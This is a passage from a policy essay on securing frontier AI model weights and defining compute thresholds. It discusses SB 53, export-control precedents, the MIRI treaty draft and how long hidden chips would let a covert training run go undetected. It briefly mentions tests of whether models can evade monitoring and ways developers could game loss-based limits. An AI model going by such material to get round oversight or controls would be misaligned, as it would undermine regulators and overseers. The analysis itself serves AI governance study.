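Poorer states also gain something from restrictions. Their hospitals and banks face the same attackers as everyone else's, often with fewer experts to defend them, so a delay before criminals get a model can help them a lot. They get the full benefit only if their defenders can use the time. The June exemptions went first to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In early July, Mythos 5 was still available only to some trusted American users, so defenders abroad couldn't use it to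 check their systems.

### Whether secure weights encourage a race

Another objection to strong weight security is that it makes developers and states hurry, because winning a race is worth more if the winner can keep its model to itself. Suppose each month of exclusive use is worth v, and a developer can finish two months earlier by skipping a safety test. If nobody can steal the model, skipping the test gains 2v, which is twice the expected gain if there is an even chance that a rival steals the model on the day it is finished.

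Weak security also encourages haste. A leader with a six-month lead and secure weights can spend two months on a test and still finish four months ahead. If a rival has stolen the leader's latest model and can develop it just as fast, neither has a lead on the next one. The leader will then finish two months behind if it runs the test and the rival doesn't. A leader that expects theft also has a reason to use each new model as soon as possible, before it loses its advantage.

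The effect of security depends partly on how close the race is. Security gives a developer with a clear lead room to slow down. When two developers are level, it doesn't give either of them that room, and it makes getting ahead more valuable. An agreement to slow down together could help, but it would be hard to keep if either developer could secretly steal the other's work and carry on.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about how rivals react. The Straits Times reports that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the American model Mythos against China, and that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. Zhou's company sells to the Chinese government and might profit from such a project. The authorities' fear was also about what an American model could do, and stronger or weaker security would not have changed that.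 Graylin and Rosenwasser give a reason to doubt that China is putting speed above all else, since Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to build demand for domestic ones.

Falling training costs weaken the claim that securing model weights makes a lead more valuable. A rival with enough compute will match the guarded model within months, so security cannot make the lead permanent. Theft can erase the whole lead at once, along with the time the leader had to test its next model. When rivals have enough compute, weak security therefore seems to give the leader more reason to rush than strong security does. This would change if a model sped up its owner's research so much that followers never caught up. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government could use a more powerful model to gain permanent military superiority. If a lead can bring that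 kind of lasting advantage, strong security makes the lead more valuable to whoever wins it, but weak security lets a rival steal the model needed to gain the advantage.

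## Writing weight controls that do not go out of date

A law that controls weights has to define which weights it covers. Legislators have usually done this by training compute, because developers can estimate it before a run begins and inspectors can check it against company records. But developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models that legislators meant to cover.

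### Lowering the threshold or releasing the weights

Legislators can correct a compute threshold in two opposite ways. They can lower it as the compute needed for a given capability falls, so that it still covers that capability, or they can release weights from control once somebody publishes an equivalent model.

To do the first, they have to lower the threshold as fast as the compute requirement falls. If the requirement falls 10× a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations has to drop to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. A training run of 10^24 operations takes 100 chips 116 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $560,000, which many universities and start-ups could pay.

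A few well-known models give an idea of who a lower threshold would cover. The compute figures are Epoch AI estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them, for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
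| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 8.6 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 7.8 × 10^23 | No | No | No |

In this small sample, the number of covered developers goes from none at 10^26 to one at 10^25 and four at 10^24. A full count would require knowing how many developers can afford a run of each size, and nobody has published those figures. If each tenfold drop in the cost of a run triples the number of developers who can afford it, 10 covered developers would become 90 after two years, and cheaper chips would add more.

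Lowering the threshold can also cover weaker models while missing stronger ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP covers only the older Qwen2.5-72B. A threshold low enough to cover models from the most efficient developers will always cover much less capable models from less efficient ones.

A legislature could write a schedule for lowering the threshold into the law, but it would have to guess how fast training requirements will fall. Suppose the schedule lowers the threshold 10× a year. If requirements fall only 3× a year, the threshold will be 37 times too low after three years and will burden many harmless developers. If they fall 20× a year, it will be eight times too high by then.

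Lifting controls on weights once an equivalent model has been published shortens the list of controlled models. The American rule of January 2025 did a version of this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. Lifting controls reduces safety little if the published model really is equivalent, because anyone who can run it no longer needs the guarded weights. But equivalence is hard to judge. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the best American models in web programming and far behind them in hacking. A rule based on a general index might have lifted controls on models much better at hacking than Kimi K3, so the comparison has to use the ability that the control is meant to withhold.

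The two corrections are useful at different times. Until somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model, a lower threshold covers more of the developers who might be the first to publish. After that, there is little reason to keep adding developers to protect a capability that anyone can download, and the control should move up to models that can do something more dangerous than the best published model can.

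### The 10^26 line in 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, though neither law is mainly a weight control. Violations of SB 53 carry civil penalties, which California's Attorney General enforces.

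California had considered a more flexible definition of "large developer". An Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a test that combined compute with annual revenue of $100 million, which the Attorney General could have updated by regulation. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. This gave companies a rule they could plan around, but only a new law can change the definition.

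Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but listed the compute threshold among the points that legislators should build on. The best evidence so far that the threshold is failing came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is SB 53's threshold, and many had taken far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous page of short posts on LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so leaving them out can't explain why the models fell below the threshold.

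Kaplan went further in the post that accompanied the disclosure, 机器之心 reports. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore use enormous amounts of compute overall while every model it trains stays below the threshold.

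"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov argued in a reply to backslashN that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. If they are, SB 53 still covers the company, though its main duties apply only to the models above the threshold. Nesov had previously guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and revised the guess after the disclosure. If someone who follows the subject closely can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't enforce a compute threshold without the developer's records.

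Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would be about right if 10^26 was the correct threshold in January 2025 and requirements have since fallen 3.3× a year. If they have fallen 10× a year, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 is about 1.2 × 10^24, so 10^25 is already eight times too high. A threshold of 10^25 would also miss Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a lower threshold because it would cover more of its competitors, though it would also cover more of Anthropic's own models.

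### Supercomputers

The United States has already had to move a computing threshold many times. In the 1990s it limited exports of fast computers, partly because they could help design nuclear weapons. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). These were the limits above which an American company needed a licence to sell to military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia:

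| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for nearly four years, then rose 95-fold in two and a half. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised that fact. Buyers could also link many slower, uncontrolled machines into a cluster. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

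Congress had made the limit harder to change. A 1997 law required the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising it for these countries, and Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. A similar wait would be a serious drawback for an AI threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in 180 days.

AI thresholds go out of date in the opposite direction from export limits on computers. Officials raised the computer limits because outdated ones covered too many harmless machines. An outdated AI threshold misses dangerous models, so legislators who want to catch the same capability have to lower it, and each reduction affects more people. Raising a limit is politically easier than lowering one because it pleases exporters. Mistakes are also harder to undo with weights, because published weights keep spreading, while a government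 that regrets raising a computer limit can at least stop further sales.

The computer controls are a better precedent for lifting controls on weights, since officials stopped restricting machines that had become common. But those machines were still just as useful for designing a bomb. Officials raised the limit because they could no longer enforce it, and a government that lifts controls on weights after an equivalent appears would be making the same concession.

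### Encryption and Unix

Critics of weight controls most readily cite encryption as a precedent. Cody recalls that the US government treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. In 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics, the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls.

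The details of the American encryption export rules fit the expiry argument quite well. For several years, the only encryption products American companies could easily export were those with 40-bit keys. From January 1997 they could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. In July 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a technical review.

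A foreign programmer could write strong encryption software from a published description in a few weeks on an ordinary computer, so export controls on such software could delay access only briefly. By contrast, someone who has read everything Anthropic has published still needs thousands of chips to train a comparable model. Wide use of encryption also mostly protects people, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help either attackers or defenders.

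Cody argues that controls on chips can work because chips are heavy and few companies make them, while a trained model can cross a border in seconds. The point about models is true once somebody has a copy outside the developer's systems, but much less so while the weights are in a data centre that limits how fast data can leave.

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, prefers a comparison with the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities received the code under strict licences that people largely ignored, and printouts circulated privately. Then Linux, a free equivalent, made the secret worthless. Muffett concludes that guarding weights will become less important as open competitors improve. By Muffett's dates, though, the restrictions on Unix lasted from about 1975 until Linux became a credible replacement around 1995. Few people would call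 a control on a dangerous model's weights pointless if the weights kept their value for 20 years. The Unix case shows that a free equivalent can end a control, but a stronger argument for Muffett's conclusion is that AI developers publish equivalents in months.

### Other ways to define covered weights

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several alternatives to compute, including benchmark scores, revenue, the number of users, how people use a model, and its parameter count. Revenue doesn't fall when training gets cheaper. A law based on revenue can also cover everything a large company makes, so the company can't escape it by training more efficiently. But a military laboratory may have no revenue, and a small company can publish a dangerous model before it earns anything.

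A capability test measures the danger more directly. A law could cover any model that completes a certain simulated cyberattack or gives novices substantial help with a weapon, however little compute was used to train it. The test would still work if training methods suddenly improved tenfold. But somebody has to test the model before its weights leave the developer, and a model judged safe can become dangerous after further training or with better tools.

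Definitions based on what software can do have gone wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on intrusion software. According to Cody, the vague wording also covered tools that security researchers use for legitimate tests, and the Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule after researchers and the industry objected. A capability test for AI faces the same problem, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

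Developers can also game a measure. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to weaken its product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. A loss limit could also have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, which had a higher loss but was more capable.

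Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. For weight controls, testing before release may matter more than the choice of measure, because if testing starts only at public release, the controls don't cover the weights during the months when they are most valuable.

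California may move in this direction. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), presents recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, a developer could no longer escape every duty by keeping training compute under 10^26 operations. Small companies would then bear some of the cost of rules that legislators wrote with large companies in mind.

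Another option is a threshold relative to the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute in the largest known run. It never needs an update, but it can rise while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. If the largest run starts at 10^26 operations and grows 4.2× a year, the threshold rises from 10^25 to about 1.8 × 10^26 in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations takes only 10^23 by then, and the threshold is about 1,800 times too high to cover it. A relative rule based on capability makes more sense for military competition, where the lead is what matters. For biological weapons, such a rule would lift controls on a model because better ones exist, even if nobody has published an equivalent.

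Expiry dates force a government to reconsider controls that may have become useless. The right period depends on which rival the control is meant to hold back. One year is often longer than the wait for an open-weight equivalent, which is roughly 2 to 12 months, but if nobody publishes an equivalent, it is far too short against a small group. The law must also specify what happens if the government misses the deadline. If the control lapses by default, a deadlocked legislature can end protection for weights that are still dangerous. If it stays in force, companies may keep paying to guard weights that no longer matter.

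A regulator with the power to adjust the threshold can react faster. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would set a threshold of 10^26 operations that a commission could change by regulation. Legislators removed a similar power from SB 53. Companies would be more likely to accept this power if the commission had to publish its evidence and could make only temporary changes without the legislature's approval.

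### Limits on training and research

All of these rules respond to falling compute requirements. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 tries to slow the fall. Its purpose, much broader than guarding weights, is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

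Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
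- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.

The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years for a secret training run of 10^24 operations. But if training methods kept getting 10× more efficient each year, two years later a run of 10^22 operations would produce the same capability, and the same chips could finish it in a week. At 3× a year, they would need 81 days.

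The coalition could respond by lowering the chip limit. To give the same assurance, the limit would have to drop below a single H100 after two and a half years if the compute needed for training fell 3× a year, or after 14 months if it fell 10× a year. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and think it would be wrong to monitor them even if it were possible. They therefore want to prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They also worry about sudden jumps such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut compute needs 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

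The draft uses a rate of 3× a year. Scher's own estimate a month later was about 20×, which strengthens the argument for research limits but makes the draft's numbers harder to defend. The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

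Research limits are hard to verify because satellites can't detect ideas. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the draft as its starting point, lists three factors that affect whether this can work: how much compute researchers need to test ideas, how rare the experts are, and how far AI takes over the research. The last was already a problem by late 2026. Inspectors can interview a few thousand people, but they learn much less if AI systems do most of the work on chips that only appear to be serving customers.

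Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that the agreement would give up useful AI, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. The agreement also depends on an early start. They want it to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The agreement would do little about dangerous weights that somebody had already published.

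### Plan A and unmonitored compute

Plan A, another proposal for an international agreement, takes the opposite approach to research. As backslashN describes it, developers would publish their algorithmic progress, and this would be safe because the authorities would monitor every cluster large enough to use the new methods. Publication has advantages, since nobody would have to police ideas, outsiders could examine the methods, and no company could gain a secret lead from them.

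It also removes the delay before methods reach rivals, so d in the earlier formula for the wait becomes zero for everyone, including people with hidden chips. The plan therefore works only until the compute that inspectors have missed is enough to train a dangerous model. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN feared that this point was close and might already have come. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more mildly that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause under the plan can't last as long.

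Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, a rival using those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

How long that protection lasts depends mainly on how many chips inspectors overlook. The table shows how long it would take before a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train could be trained in one year on hidden H100s, assuming methods keep improving and the chips run at full rated speed.

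| Hidden chips | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1,000 | 13 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Real clusters run more slowly, and training adds a year. Even so, a plan that publishes every method could hold for several years only if inspectors found nearly all the large clusters and progress was at the slow end of the range. With 1,000 missing chips and progress at 10× a year, a covert project could start its one-year run in about six months and finish about 18 months from now. The MIRI draft would give inspectors more time to find those chips, but only if the coalition could stop people from improving the methods.
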